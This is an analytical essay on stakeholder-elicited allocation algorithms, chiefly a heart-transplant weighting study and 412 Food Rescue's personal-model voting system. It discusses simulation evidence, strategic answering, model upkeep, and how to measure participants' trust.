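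However, the rule in the second column reaches 0.92 without asking stakeholders anything. It gives each heart to the patient with the most life-years to gain. Switching from the current policy to this rule raises utility by 0.122, which is 92% of the total improvement of 0.133. The large gap between 0.66 and 0.95 is therefore mostly evidence for using predicted life-years, and much weaker evidence for asking 26 people what they want.

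The elicited weights may still have affected who gets a heart. Compared with the rule that considers only life-years, the optimised policy raised the transplant rate by 5.4 percentage points among patients from disadvantaged communities and by 3.3 points among hard-to-match patients, but yielded 0.11 fewer life-years per heart. By the conversions on the participants' screens, that is roughly 54 more transplants a year for the first group and 80 more for the second, with about 385 fewer life-years. Judging whether this is a good trade requires some statement of values.

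But we can't tell whether these particular weights were needed to produce the policy. An optimiser given equal weights for all six objectives might have found much the same policy. The study doesn't include that comparison, which would be the most direct test of what eliciting the weights added.

The average distance hearts travelled also rose by 20%, from 610 to 731 miles. This increase may matter more than the weight of 0.04 suggests, because a heart lasts less than about four hours outside the body. *A Comprehensive Review of the 2018 United Network for Organ Sharing* reports that wider sharing under the 2018 heart policy had already lengthened the time hearts went without blood supply from 3.0 to 3.4 hours. The survival predictions may account for some of this danger. If they don't, the respondents should have learned about it before they decided how much distance mattered.

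### How far to trust the simulated years

The improvement in life-years depends on statistical estimates of how long each patient would live with and without a particular heart. The policies in the second and third columns use these estimates to choose patients, and the simulator appears to score every policy with the same estimates, which gives those two policies an advantage. Suppose ten patients would each gain six years, but the predictions are typically off by two years in either direction. On average, the patient with the highest prediction will appear to gain about nine years but will actually gain six. The current policy doesn't use these predictions to select patients, so its figure is not inflated in this way.

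Zilberstein and colleagues tested the policy on months it had not seen in training, which guards against some errors. But they fitted the survival estimates to records from 1987 to 2022, a period that includes those months. A fairer test would use one set of estimates to choose patients and another, fitted to separate data, to score the results.

In the simulation, a rule that ignores urgency led to no more deaths on the waiting list than the current policy, even though the current policy puts urgent patients first. The current categories may be poor at finding the patients in most danger, as Lyden and colleagues' results suggest, or the simulator may not capture how quickly the sickest patients get worse. The case for replacing the current policy depends a good deal on which explanation is right.

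### What yearly totals leave out

Age is not among the six objectives, but younger patients often have more years to gain, so a person who votes for more life-years may unknowingly be voting to pass over many older patients. A question about a 35-year-old and a 65-year-old would make this clear. Some people would be comfortable with the choice, while others might decide that they care about life-years only up to a point. The neural network's correction makes individual decisions even harder to explain. A lung patient can see how many points each factor contributed, but a heart patient has no similar breakdown of the network's number to check.

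The weighted sum is another limitation. It treats a fall in the transplant rate for disadvantaged communities from 60% to 50% as being as bad as a fall from 30% to 20%. Someone who thinks no group should drop below a minimum can't express that, and an optimiser will trade any loss on one objective for large enough gains on the others. The organisation could add a minimum as a fixed limit, but it would have to ask people about it separately.

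Questions about yearly totals can also describe results that could not occur. In the example question, Option A has 3,857 transplants a year, but the mileage figures on the same screen imply only about 3,500 donor hearts. Waiting-list survival differs by 14 percentage points between the options, but by at most 0.3 points among the four simulated policies. Respondents gave waiting-list survival their second-largest weight, yet it barely helps to choose between the policies.

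The researchers deliberately included combinations that today's system can't deliver, because they wanted weights that would remain useful if the supply of hearts or medical practice changed. That aim is sensible, but the approach assumes that people weigh large, imaginary differences the same way as small, real ones.

### Choosing among finished policies

In the 2026 kidney work by Vayanos and colleagues, people compare whole policies and are not asked about years that could not happen. As Zilberstein and colleagues describe it, every option comes from a simulation of a policy that the system could adopt now. The program then uses people's answers to select a policy from this fixed set. Johnston and colleagues' study of Covid care, which shares an author with the kidney work, did much the same with 25 policies.

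With a fixed set of policies, the program doesn't need to estimate weights more precisely than its recommendation requires, and people see what they would actually get. But whoever draws up the set limits the choice and may leave out the best policy. If the supply of donors changes, people's old answers may not show which of the new policies they would prefer. The heart transplant method handles both problems better because its weights can guide a search through policies that nobody has thought of yet.

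The two approaches work well in sequence. An organisation could first elicit weights and use them to design three or four policies, including one that considers only life-years. It could then show stakeholders the simulated results of each policy, along with examples of patients who would get a heart under one policy but not another. Zilberstein and colleagues point out that the second phase of their questioning can run on any finite list of results, including simulated ones, so the same software could handle both steps. If people reject the policy based on their own weights, the individual cases may reveal an objective that the weights left out.

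## Testing on past cases and putting the system to use

Before anyone depends on a collective algorithm, an organisation can run the finished program on old cases to see what it would do. This requires a record of each case and the options available at the time. The program should work through the cases in date order and, after each simulated delivery, update any factor that depends on earlier deliveries, such as weeks since the last donation. Otherwise it would choose the same neglected pantry day after day.

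### Five months of donations, replayed

Lee and colleagues ran their 23 personal models, with the voting weights that participants had chosen, on 1,760 donations that 169 donors made between March and August 2018. The charity's database held 380 eligible organisations, of which 277 had received food in that period. For each donation, the program removed any organisation that had not yet joined, did not take that type of food, or would not be open for at least two hours between the donation and 6 pm. The models then voted on the rest. The researchers compared the results with the dispatchers' actual choices:

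| Result | Dispatchers | Personal models |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index of donations per organisation | 68 | 42 |
| Median donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Share of donations going to the bottom half of organisations | About 5% | About 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median household income in the recipient's area | $42,255 | $40,275 |
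| Median distance from donor to recipient | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The Gini index measures inequality. It is 0 if every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 if one organisation gets them all. Organisations received an average of 4.6 donations each, so an index of 68 means that two organisations picked at random differ by about 6.3 donations on average, and 42 means they differ by about 3.9. The researchers also tried picking an eligible organisation at random each time, which gave an index of 32. With this many donations, luck alone would produce an index of about 26, and the filters probably account for the rest.

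The models sent food to poorer areas and over shorter distances than the dispatchers did, although the charity had expected a trade-off between the two. Both could improve before the aims conflicted because the dispatchers had chosen from the places they could remember, while the program compared every eligible organisation, including some that were both nearby and in poor areas.

The Gini index compares organisations without accounting for how many people each one feeds. Four carloads of 60 meals each provide 12 meals per client for a programme with 20 clients, but only about half a meal per client for a pantry with 500. A fairer test would also report meals per client.

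The 1,760 donations were also a small part of the charity's work. *Efficiency and Fairness of Food Rescue Platforms* (Yuan, Lo and colleagues, 2019) reports 20,536 rescues (trips to collect and deliver food) between 1 January and 25 August 2018. Volunteers handled 14,967 of these, and all but 387 of the volunteers' trips were regular pickups scheduled in advance. About 11,000 regular pickups took place from March onwards, six times the number of donations in the simulation. Lee and colleagues don't explain the difference. They may have left out most regular pickups because the recipients were already fixed. If so, the fall from 68 to 42 applies to only a fraction of the food, and the overall distribution would change much less.

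### Phone calls and drivers

The simulation assumed that whichever organisation the program chose would take the food. *Improving Efficiency of Volunteer-Based Food Rescue Operations* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) reports that in practice the dispatcher phones recipients one after another until one accepts. The dispatcher decides whom to call first partly by how willing each recipient seems. The comparison is therefore between organisations that had agreed to take the food and organisations that nobody had asked. The filters for opening hours and food type would catch some refusals, but they would not detect a full fridge or an unanswered phone.

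Refusals could bring back much of the original skew. Suppose the program ranks each of two pantries first half the time, and the dispatcher calls the other one if the first refuses. One pantry accepts 90% of the time, and the other, which has a single part-time worker, accepts 30% of the time. The pantry that accepts more often ends up with 77% of the donations and the other with 17%, while 7% go to neither.

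A volunteer also has to make the trip. Shi and colleagues examined 4,574 rescues from March 2018 to May 2019. Nobody claimed 672 of them, or 15%. Very active volunteers, whom the dispatcher had probably called, claimed another 77 only in the last hour. The shorter median distance in the simulation is encouraging, but the longest trips may not be any shorter. Location may matter too, since Yuan and colleagues found that rescues failed much more often in some parts of the county than in others. *Contextual Budget Bandit for Food Rescue Volunteer Engagement* (2025) cites a 2021 finding that algorithms for notifying volunteers can cause severe geographical disparities in which rescues succeed. A program could therefore direct more food to poor areas but still deliver less there.

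Researchers could answer part of this question with existing records. Shi and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a volunteer will claim a trip, using facts such as distance, weather and the number of active volunteers nearby. When comparing a claimed trip with an unclaimed one, the model gives the claimed trip a higher chance of being claimed 81% of the time. Researchers could run this model on the trips that the personal models would have created and see whether expected claims fall. The predictions would be less reliable for kinds of trips that dispatchers rarely posted. To estimate refusals, staff would have to log every call, including unsuccessful ones.

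### Participants' values or any consistent rule

A much simpler rule can also spread donations evenly. Using the charity's 2018 records, Yuan and colleagues tested a rule that gives each donation to the recipient that has received the least so far, among those a volunteer is likely to deliver to. When everyone has reached a set amount, the count starts again. In the version closest to taking turns, every recipient got between 25 and 33 donations, whereas the actual numbers ranged from 0 to 420. The rule does not take poverty into account or require anyone to answer comparison questions.

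The personal models spread food evenly and also favoured poorer areas, but any formula that gives poverty enough weight will favour poorer areas. Lee and colleagues measured success by distance, poverty, income, food access and the spread of donations, all of which the models' own factors cover. The results therefore show that the program follows the participants' weights, but not that those weights were better than ones a researcher might have made up.

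Rerunning the same donations with the same filters, but with different rules in place of the personal models, would help separate these explanations:

| Replacement rule | What a similar result would suggest |
|---|---|
| Choose the nearest eligible organisation | The shorter trips didn't depend on the votes |
| Choose the organisation that has waited longest | The even spread didn't depend on the votes |
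| Give every factor equal weight, favouring near, poor and long-waiting organisations | Looking at every organisation matters more than the exact weights |
| Try 1,000 sets of random weights that favour the same things | The participants' weights were nothing special |
| Fit one formula to everybody's answers | Separate models added little |
| Use only the three staff models | Wider participation changed little |

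The equal-weights rule is the most important of these, as it was for the heart transplant study. Two rules can produce similar totals while sending food to different places, so researchers should also count how often the chosen organisation changes. They could then show participants the donations on which the panel's choice and the equal-weights choice differ, without saying which is which, and ask where the food should go. If people prefer the panel's choice only about half the time, the year of sessions did not visibly improve the decisions, though it might still have made people more willing to accept them.

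### The dispatcher's screen

Lee and colleagues built their tool into the customer database that 412 Food Rescue already used. It shows twelve recommended organisations, and the dispatcher picks one. For each organisation, the screen shows:

- its voting score, next to the highest score it could have received if every model had ranked it first
- its average position in each stakeholder group's rankings
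- its factors, with a yellow highlight on any factor where it is in the top 10% of recipients, such as those with the highest poverty rates

The voting score is easy to misread because a high percentage doesn't necessarily mean strong support. With 380 organisations and 100 votes, the maximum is 37,900 points. An organisation that scores 80% of the maximum was ranked about 77th on average, and one that scores 95% was ranked about 20th. Lee and colleagues suggest that the score can indicate how far participants agree, but an organisation that everyone ranks 20th has the same score as one that half the votes rank first and the other half 39th. The group rankings show such a split only if it is between groups. The twelve recommendations also often included no group's first choice, so dispatchers couldn't see what any one group most wanted.

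The yellow highlights show where an organisation stands out, which may not be why it won. A factor can be highlighted even if the models give it almost no weight. It would be more informative to show how many points each factor added to the organisation's utility, averaged over the models.

The program chose the recipient in the simulation, so the published results describe a fully automatic system. If dispatchers kept picking the most familiar name among the twelve, some of the old skew would return. Researchers could find the limits of the dispatchers' effect by running the donations twice more, always choosing the recipient among the twelve that had received the most food in one run and the least in the other.

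### Testing on live donations

The next step is a silent run of a few weeks, in which the program produces its list for each live donation but dispatchers don't see it. Staff check the list for organisations that have closed or can't take the food, and researchers record where the dispatcher's choice appears on it.

After that, the organisation can run a randomised trial, randomly choosing the weeks in which dispatchers see the list. Randomising by week is better than randomising by donation because each delivery changes which recipients have waited longest when the next donation arrives. The organisation should measure refused calls, unclaimed trips, wasted food, meals per client and how often dispatchers choose a recipient outside the list.

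412 Food Rescue has taken part in a trial like this for a different algorithm, which picks the volunteers to notify about each trip. *A Deployment Study of a Data-Driven Volunteer Engagement System for Food Security* describes tests of that system on historical data and then in a randomised trial, where volunteers claimed significantly more trips. Real use can also reveal effects on waste. Stanford's *Researchers tap data science to aid volunteering nonprofits* (2026) reports that a redesigned matching system at Feeding America, a national food bank network, sent more food to smaller food banks and reduced waste.

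### What 412 Food Rescue uses now

Lee and colleagues planned to put their system into use next. There is no published evidence that they did, or that the personal models ever recommended a recipient for a live donation. Ariel Procaccia, one of the researchers, presented only the results on historical data in a lecture seven years later (Procaccia (2026), in *Social Choice and AI*). A small trial could have gone unreported, but regular use would probably have left some record.

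The charity now uses a simpler tool. Its dispatchers work on Food Rescue Hero, a software platform shared by food rescue organisations across North America. In 2024 the platform introduced Suggested Nonprofits, which gives the dispatcher a ranked list of possible recipients for each donation. Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution* says the work began in partnership with researchers including Min Kyung Lee, who led the 2019 study. The tool removes organisations that are closed or can't accept the food, then ranks the others higher if they are near the donor or haven't received food recently. Food Rescue Hero's description mentions no personal models, votes or voting weights.

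So Food Rescue Hero seems to have kept the research's list of useful facts and its ranked screen, but not the part that gave stakeholders a vote. In Lee and colleagues' terms, this is closer to mediated than to direct governance. The ranking also leaves out neighbourhood need. Food Rescue Hero wanted to include local food insecurity, but found that it isn't measured consistently across the areas it serves. Unlike the personal models, the ranking would therefore contain nothing intended to favour poorer neighbourhoods.

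Logan Laizure, the lead dispatch coordinator at 412 Food Rescue, says the tool has helped experienced staff send donations to newer or underserved organisations and has made it easier to train new staff. Ridge, in *People Over Algorithms*, reports that across the platform, the organisations in the lowest quarter for rescues received have doubled the number they receive since the launch. This is encouraging, but there was no comparison group, and some organisations are in the lowest quarter because they have just joined or had a bad few months, so their numbers would have risen anyway. The increase may also be small. If the bottom half gets 5% of donations, as in the 2018 records, the bottom quarter gets at most 2.5%, and doubling this would redirect at most another 2.5%.

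Ridge, who works for the platform, also says that people should make the decisions, because a dispatcher may know that a shelter is unusually full on a rainy night. Since May 2025 the charity has used other software, *RescueLens* (2025), a language-model tool that sorts volunteers' feedback and updates their directions but doesn't choose recipients.

No source explains why the charity has a simple ranking instead of personal models. The work of keeping the models up to date may be one reason.

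### Keeping the models up to date

Lee and colleagues wanted to explore an open system in which people could join at any time and update their models by answering more questions. This would keep the panel up to date, but it would also make the voting rule unstable, since one enthusiastic group could sign up twenty friends. An organisation could accept new answers continuously but release a new version of the program only twice a year. Before each release, it should rerun recent donations with the old and new versions and compare the results. It should also keep every old version to explain past recommendations.

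A person's model should be retrained only on that person's own answers. Dispatchers' daily choices take no extra effort to collect, but if a volunteer's model were trained on them, its votes would reflect the dispatchers' preferences instead of the volunteer's.

People's models should expire after they leave, because otherwise the program would gradually fill with the views of people no longer involved with the charity. A departing staff member's model could keep voting for up to six months while a successor builds one. The organisation should recruit a replacement from the same group and ask anyone who leaves whether they want their model to keep voting in the meantime.

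A less obvious problem arises when the charity adds a factor, such as whether each pantry has a freezer. The old comparisons didn't include freezers, so every existing model gives them a weight of zero. Each participant could answer 15 or 20 new comparisons in which this factor varies, or set its points by hand. If people who have left keep their votes, their models will in effect vote that freezers don't matter, though those people never said so.

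Anyone who changes the scale of an existing factor must also adjust its weight in every model. Otherwise, if a programmer changes the scale so that a poverty rate of 40% counts as 1 instead of 60%, each percentage point of poverty will matter one and a half times as much.

The list of recipients also changes quickly, with 46 organisations joining in the five months that Lee and colleagues studied. A formula can rank a new organisation as soon as staff enter its details, but one that has never had a donation looks like the most neglected in the city and may get too much at first. To avoid this, the charity could treat it as having waited an average time. The charity also needs a rule for missing details. Food Rescue Hero spent months before its launch tracking gaps in its partners' records, and lets each partner decide whether to include organisations with missing data in the suggestions.

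The program's success can also change how much each factor affects decisions. If the program spreads food evenly, waiting times will become more alike, so distance and poverty will decide more donations even though nobody's weights have changed.

### Answering in one's own interest

Lee and colleagues say it is "virtually impossible" for participants to gain by answering strategically. They argue that each participant's model votes on many unpredictable donations, so the participant can't foresee how a false answer will affect any one of them. They add that this still needs to be tested in the real world.

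The argument works for a single donation but is much weaker over hundreds, because a pantry's size and its neighbourhood's poverty rate stay the same from one donation to the next. An employee of a pantry in a very poor area could choose the poorer neighbourhood in every comparison, and the resulting model would favour that pantry for every donation. This is easier than the exaggeration that Feffer and colleagues describe, because the employee doesn't need to know anybody else's weights. It may not be dishonest, since people who run small pantries may believe that small pantries deserve more.

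A pantry could gain little per donation from a model that favours it, but a lot compared with what it normally gets. Each recipient organisation's model had 3 of the 100 votes, so moving its own pantry from 190th place to first would add 3 × 189 = 567 points, or 1.5% of the maximum. Those points would change the result only when the pantry was already close behind the winner. But an average organisation won only about one donation in 380, or 4.6 over the five months. If the extra points changed just one donation in 500, the pantry would receive 3.5 more over the same period.

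Several things limit the gain. A weighted sum scores traits, not individual organisations, so similar pantries benefit too. A mid-sized pantry in an average neighbourhood has no extreme trait to reward. All the groups already favoured needier recipients, so a model built from honest answers might have ranked a pantry in a poor area highly anyway. Once a pantry starts receiving more food, the models that favour long-waiting organisations rank it lower again.

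Written rules are easier to abuse. A participant could award 30 points for having 40 to 60 clients and another 30 for a poverty rate between 10% and 12%, a combination that might fit only one organisation. A researcher sitting beside the participant would probably notice this, but it might go unnoticed in an open online system.

The researchers could have tested their claim with what they already had, by replacing one recipient's model with a selfish version, rerunning the 1,760 donations, and counting how many more that recipient won. Repeating this for each of the eight recipients, and then for several at once, would show whether the problem is serious. The test should also cover staff, because each staff model had five times as many votes and a dispatcher may have favourite organisations.

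If the gains are large, the program can ignore each participant's vote on their own organisation and use the average position the other models give it. Participants could still harm close rivals by ranking them last, but they would have to push down many organisations to gain much.

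## Finding out whether participants trust the system

An algorithm that spreads food more evenly when tested on past records can still fail if drivers ignore the trips it assigns or pantries stop answering the phone. Whether they cooperate depends on several kinds of trust, and a person can have one without the others. A volunteer may trust her own model to vote as she would, but distrust the combined algorithm because of how other people's models vote. She may think the algorithm is fair but the charity is careless. She may also be happy with all of it until a decision goes against her, so a separate question is needed about whether she would accept being bound by the result.

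### What the Pittsburgh participants said

Lee and colleagues report that participants felt confident that the models they chose represented their beliefs. V1, a volunteer, at first doubted that an algorithm could be useful for such a complex decision. By the end of the session on choosing a model, V1 "wholeheartedly" trusted the algorithm, after seeing how much work went into the two models and how well they predicted V1's answers.

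All the participants said that the combined algorithm and the charity seemed fairer and more trustworthy because the charity cared about fairness, was open to new ideas and included several groups. Six said that because people had participated, the algorithm reflected more than the assumptions of the staff and developers. R1, who managed a human services programme, thought the result would be fair only if it averaged everybody's views, because any one person's experience is subjective.

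Participants also accepted the Borda count. Five liked that it gave every organisation a score. Four called it democratic or compared it to an election, although the researchers had kept "democratic" out of their description. But three participants had trouble thinking of an alternative, and one of them, R2, said he was fine with the rule for that reason. The researchers could have shown participants a donation for which the Borda count and a majority vote pick different charities, and asked which result was fairer.

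Nearly all participants were glad that a human dispatcher would make the final choice, though two said that full automation might be more efficient. F3, a staff member, pointed out that a dispatcher has information the program never will, such as which place loves peaches and bakes them into pies. R2 added that the program could restrain a dispatcher's favouritism. Participants therefore trusted a program supervised by a person, but the published simulation tested the program alone.

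Eight participants became more sympathetic to the charity, four of them because they had learned how hard it is to match donations. Two volunteers, V3 and V6, said they might volunteer more, and R2 said his centre might accept more donations.

The interviews provide almost no evidence about whether participants would be willing to be bound by the system's decisions. Participants picked charities from the recommendations on a researcher's laptop, and nobody had to live with a result they disliked. F3 came closest to addressing the question when she discussed the group rankings on the dispatcher's screen. She said she would not base a decision on them alone but might use them to break a tie between two similar organisations.

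### V6 and the case for publishing models

In the last session, the researchers showed participants graphs of each group's average model. Eight people were reassured that everyone shared the same basic principles, and three were pleased to see differences. V6, a volunteer in her twenties, cared most about food access, income and poverty, and was troubled that the staff's average model gave them much less weight than travel time and the date of the last donation. She still called the algorithm fair because everybody had helped to make it, but she trusted the charity less because she inferred that its staff believed in different principles.

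She also doubted that the other participants had taken enough care, because her own model had taken a lot of effort and she couldn't tell whether they had put in as much. She had reason to know how hard it was to build a good model, since her learned model had predicted her answers much less well than her written rule had. Her doubt was reasonable too, because the program included models from eight people who had left early. She still trusted the algorithm, but was glad that a person would check its choices.

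V6 therefore trusted the algorithm, trusted the charity less than before, and was thinking of volunteering more. A single question about "trust in the system" would not have revealed these differences.

If the staff really do care less about need than she does, her lower trust is accurate, and keeping the models private would only have preserved a mistaken belief. She also hoped the staff would see the difference on the dispatcher's screen and reconsider, which they couldn't do if the models stayed private.

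A better objection is that a graph shows weights without reasons. F3, for example, had set aside her own need-based rule for practical reasons, and her colleagues may have reasoned the same way. If so, what V6 saw as a difference in principle was at least partly a judgment about logistics. An explanation from the staff might have restored some of her trust, or given her something more specific to argue with.

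An organisation should therefore publish each group's average model with a few sentences from the group explaining its largest weights. It should wait until people have chosen their models, so that nobody copies the majority. To address V6's other doubt, it can report how many comparisons each group answered and how well the models predicted new answers. Small groups need more care. In a group of three, each member can use their own model and the group average to work out the average of the other two, so the organisation should ask all three for permission before publishing.

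### Weaknesses in the interview evidence

These findings describe what happened in one project, but they can't show that participation caused the trust. Fifteen people completed all the individual sessions. Three were the charity's own staff, and the other 12 had answered its email and then stayed for a year. Even if the 15 had been a random sample of the charity's stakeholders, a unanimous answer from them would be compatible with about one in five of all stakeholders disagreeing. The eight people who left cited changes in their jobs or schedules, but people who have lost faith in a project also tend to give reasons like these.

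The study had no comparison group. Some participants might have become just as trusting after a year of friendly conversations about food rescue, even if no model had been built. Others might have felt the same about a program that the researchers had written alone and explained well.

The interviewers also belonged to the team that had built the system, and it is awkward to tell someone who has spent hours modeling your preferences that you don't trust the result. One donor, D2, said the algorithm was fair because he had come to know and trust the researchers. That is a sensible reason for him, but it wouldn't apply to a new volunteer who has never met them, or to D2 himself if another team took over the software.

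Lee and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They warn readers not to judge an opinion's importance by how many people held it, and they planned a field deployment to study long-term effects and behaviour.

### Experiments on having a say

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned some people to build a voting model and then compared their trust with other people's. The closest is *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), which studied people on the losing side of a decision.

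The researchers recruited 181 American crowd workers and randomly assigned them to four groups. Two groups talked to an AI interviewer for 45 minutes about their lives and their views on workplace policies. One of these groups and one other group used a display that placed each interviewee according to how strongly a language model predicted they would support a proposal. They could click on a figure to read about that person and hear parts of the interview. Everyone voted on three proposals, such as a minimum wage of $30 an hour, and was then told that each decision had gone against them, a result the researchers had fixed in advance.

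The table gives the effects in standard deviations. Each column shows the effect of one treatment for people who did not receive the other.

| Measure | Seeing others' views | Being interviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding how the decision was reached | +0.77 | No significant effect |
| Trust in the process | +0.71 | No significant effect |
| Willingness to comply | +0.34 (p = 0.06) | No significant effect |
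| Feeling heard | +0.29 (p = 0.06) | +0.51 |

An effect of 0.71 is large. It means roughly 76% of the people who saw the display trusted the process more than the average person who didn't. People who saw the display also found others more rational and more worthy of respect, but were no more willing to interact with them. The display did not measurably change support for the policies themselves.

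The display had a smaller effect on trust among people who had also done the interview. The effect was smaller by 0.53, which leaves about 0.18. With fewer than 50 people in each group, an effect that small is indistinguishable from zero. Fulay and colleagues suggest that interviewed people felt more invested and so reacted more strongly to losing. One interviewed participant said afterwards that when a decision went their way, "they must have listened", but that a loss would have felt like not being heard.

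Participants in Pittsburgh both contributed their judgments and saw other people's models. In this experiment, seeing others' views added much less trust for people who had also contributed an interview, so the Pittsburgh participants' trust might drop once decisions start going against them. But the experiment involved strangers with no stake in the outcome for about two hours at most, and giving an interview is very different from having a model that keeps voting on your behalf. The experiment does support publishing reasons alongside weights, since the display that raised trust let people hear the experiences behind others' views.

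In a second experiment, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), participants chose whether to rely on a model's predictions. Of those who could adjust the predictions, 73.9% relied on the model, compared with 51.1% of those who couldn't. Explaining how the model worked made little difference (63.9% against 60.2%), although a study of 180 people could miss an effect of ten percentage points or more.

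In food rescue, the dispatcher has this kind of control because they can reject a recommendation. A volunteer whose model has about 3 of 100 votes has no comparable control, but she can correct her own model. These results suggest that being able to change her model may increase her trust more than seeing a graph of it.

### People who took no part

Most drivers, donors and clients would never build a model, so it matters what they think of a system that others designed. *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement in citizens’ perception* reports two studies of this question, with more than 3,000 people in Germany. Each person chose ten times between two versions of an algorithm, with the option of rejecting both. The algorithm predicted burglaries in the first study, and either burglaries or skin cancer in the second. The versions differed in cost, transparency,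 effectiveness and stakeholder involvement. Stakeholders either had no role, gave opinions, or had to consent to the algorithm's use.

Involving stakeholders made people more likely to choose an algorithm, but effectiveness mattered most. In the second study, people valued some form of transparency about as much as correctly predicting 4 more cases in every 100 when the algorithm caught only 5 to 15. That rose to more than 6 additional cases when it caught 85 to 95. They valued involvement less than transparency. These gains in effectiveness are not all that small, although the researchers describe people as trading away safeguards for small gains. Going from 5 burglaries to 9 nearly doubles the number predicted, and going from 85 cancers to 91 reduces the number missed from 15 to 9.

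The studies found no sign that asking for stakeholders' consent impressed people more than asking for their opinions. An organisation that wants outsiders' approval therefore has little incentive to seek consent, which would give stakeholders a stronger role.

In an American study, *What Do People Want From Algorithms?*, Haim and Yogev (2025) asked 1,213 adults to judge proposals for using algorithms in government programmes. The features they name as key are an explanation of the decision, notice that an algorithm is in use, a chance to be heard, and human supervision. Stakeholder engagement isn't among them, although Haim and Yogev had expected it to raise support. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, in *Fair governance with humans and machines*, also found that people rated decisions as fairest when a machine made predictions and humans were heavily involved, and as least fair when a machine decided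 alone. The Pittsburgh participants' relief about the dispatcher thus seems to be widely shared.

All three studies used hypothetical scenarios. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) cites a warning that studies relying only on such scenarios can miss the complications of real settings. People who say they would accept a decision may feel differently when a van fails to arrive.

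### Approval without power

Even if participation raises trust, that may not be a good thing. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation involves people without giving up any control and then uses their involvement to justify what it does. They write that international development agencies have used participation to overcome local resistance to their schemes. Some cities require workshops before they approve a building project, but the experts who run them may ignore what residents say.

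Sloane and colleagues distinguish three kinds of participation: work, such as labelling data; consultation, which is short and occasional; and justice, which needs a lasting partnership. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) describes the third kind as communities helping to decide whether and how a model should be built. In an older example from *Power to the People?* (2022), large American office technology companies involved users in design in the 1970s and 1980s. The products improved, but the process was very unlikely to give those users more power.

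Organisations have good reason to want participants' approval. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) finds that 16 organisations promote stakeholder involvement as a way to increase public understanding and trust. Delgado and colleagues list greater legitimacy for the designers as one motive for inviting people to take part. They also report that critics call it "pseudo-participation" when people can only select or evaluate options someone else has defined, and a pairwise comparison looks much like that.

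Parts of this criticism apply to the Pittsburgh project. Participants helped decide how the algorithm would rank charities, but not whether there should be an algorithm. Staff had the largest voting share, the clients had no models, and the charity was free to drop the system. If the charity had used the system and told the public that the community had designed it, the claim would have been misleading.

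Participants arguably had more power than people at a workshop, because their answers set the weights. But if a rerun with only the staff's models gave much the same recommendations, the other groups would have had little influence, even if they felt they had more.

Another reply is that without participation, staff would have made the same decisions from memory, and even a small say is better than none. This is true as long as the small say doesn't replace a larger one. For example, a pantry client who wants a different delivery schedule is worse off if the charity can answer every complaint by saying that its algorithm is fair.

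A third reply is that V6 learned something about the charity by participating that she could not have learned from outside, and she used it to criticise the staff. Organisers who only wanted to manufacture consent would have been foolish to show her those graphs. So the risk is lower when participants can see how their views compare with the organisation's and are free to speak publicly about any differences.

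Sloane and colleagues accept short consultations if organisers design them for the particular setting, and they want people who contribute work to give consent and receive payment. They also warn that companies can co-opt the language of design justice without practising it. To guard against this, a food charity should state next to any claim of community involvement who took part, how many votes each group had, what participants could not change and how often dispatchers choose a charity outside the list. It should also let participants withdraw their models, and it should publish how many do.

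### Measuring trust before, during and after use

The organisation should ask about each kind of trust separately and compare the answers with what people do.

| Kind of trust | Question | Behaviour to record |
|---|---|---|
| In one's own model | Would you let it vote for a month without checking it? | Requests to see, change or withdraw the model |
| In the combined algorithm | Are its decisions consistent, unbiased, ethical and based on accurate information? | Whether people choose it over a dispatcher working alone |
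| In the organisation | Does it treat you with respect, and would it follow a result it disliked? | Trips driven, donations offered and accepted |
| Willingness to be bound | Will you go along with this decision, which you opposed? | Refused calls, unclaimed trips, complaints and choices outside the list |

The second row adapts four questions from *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025), which used them to ask about hiring and bail decisions. People's answers to the four questions agreed closely with each other (a reliability of 0.91 out of a maximum of 1), so the organisation can average them into one score.

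Before the first session, someone who isn't building the system should ask future participants whichever of these questions already apply, and ask the same of drivers, recipients and clients who won't take part. The organisation should then randomly assign people willing to build a model to three groups. The first group builds models, the second reads an honest account of how the first group did so, and the third learns only that new software will suggest recipients. Comparing the first two groups shows how much taking part adds to trust, and comparing the last two shows how much knowing that others took part adds.

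This study needs many more people than the Pittsburgh panel had. An 80% chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation requires about 63 people in each group, and the same chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations requires about 175. One charity may not have that many willing stakeholders, but several charities that use the same software could run the study together.

The organisation should repeat the questions after one, three and six months of use, and ask about particular decisions that went for and against each person. If the process is fair, the gap between those two answers should be small. *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) offers a way to measure the gap. Researchers randomly told people that an algorithm had passed or failed them. A charity can do this without inventing results by tossing a coin when two pantries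 are almost tied, telling both what happened and asking each how fair the decision was.

The organisation should also check that people's trust depends on the quality of the recommendations. Twice a year, it can show people two unlabelled lists of recommendations for the same donations, one from the panel's models and one from a program with random weights. If people trust both lists equally, their trust probably comes from the charity's reputation or from liking the researchers, and they could miss a faulty update.

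After a year, the independent interviewer should ask everyone who started, including people who left or withdrew their models, whether they want to keep the system, change it or go back to dispatchers working alone. The organisation should say in advance what result would make it stop, such as a majority against the system in any one group, including clients. It should publish each group's answers separately, because an average could hide that the pantries no longer trust the system even though staff are happy with it.
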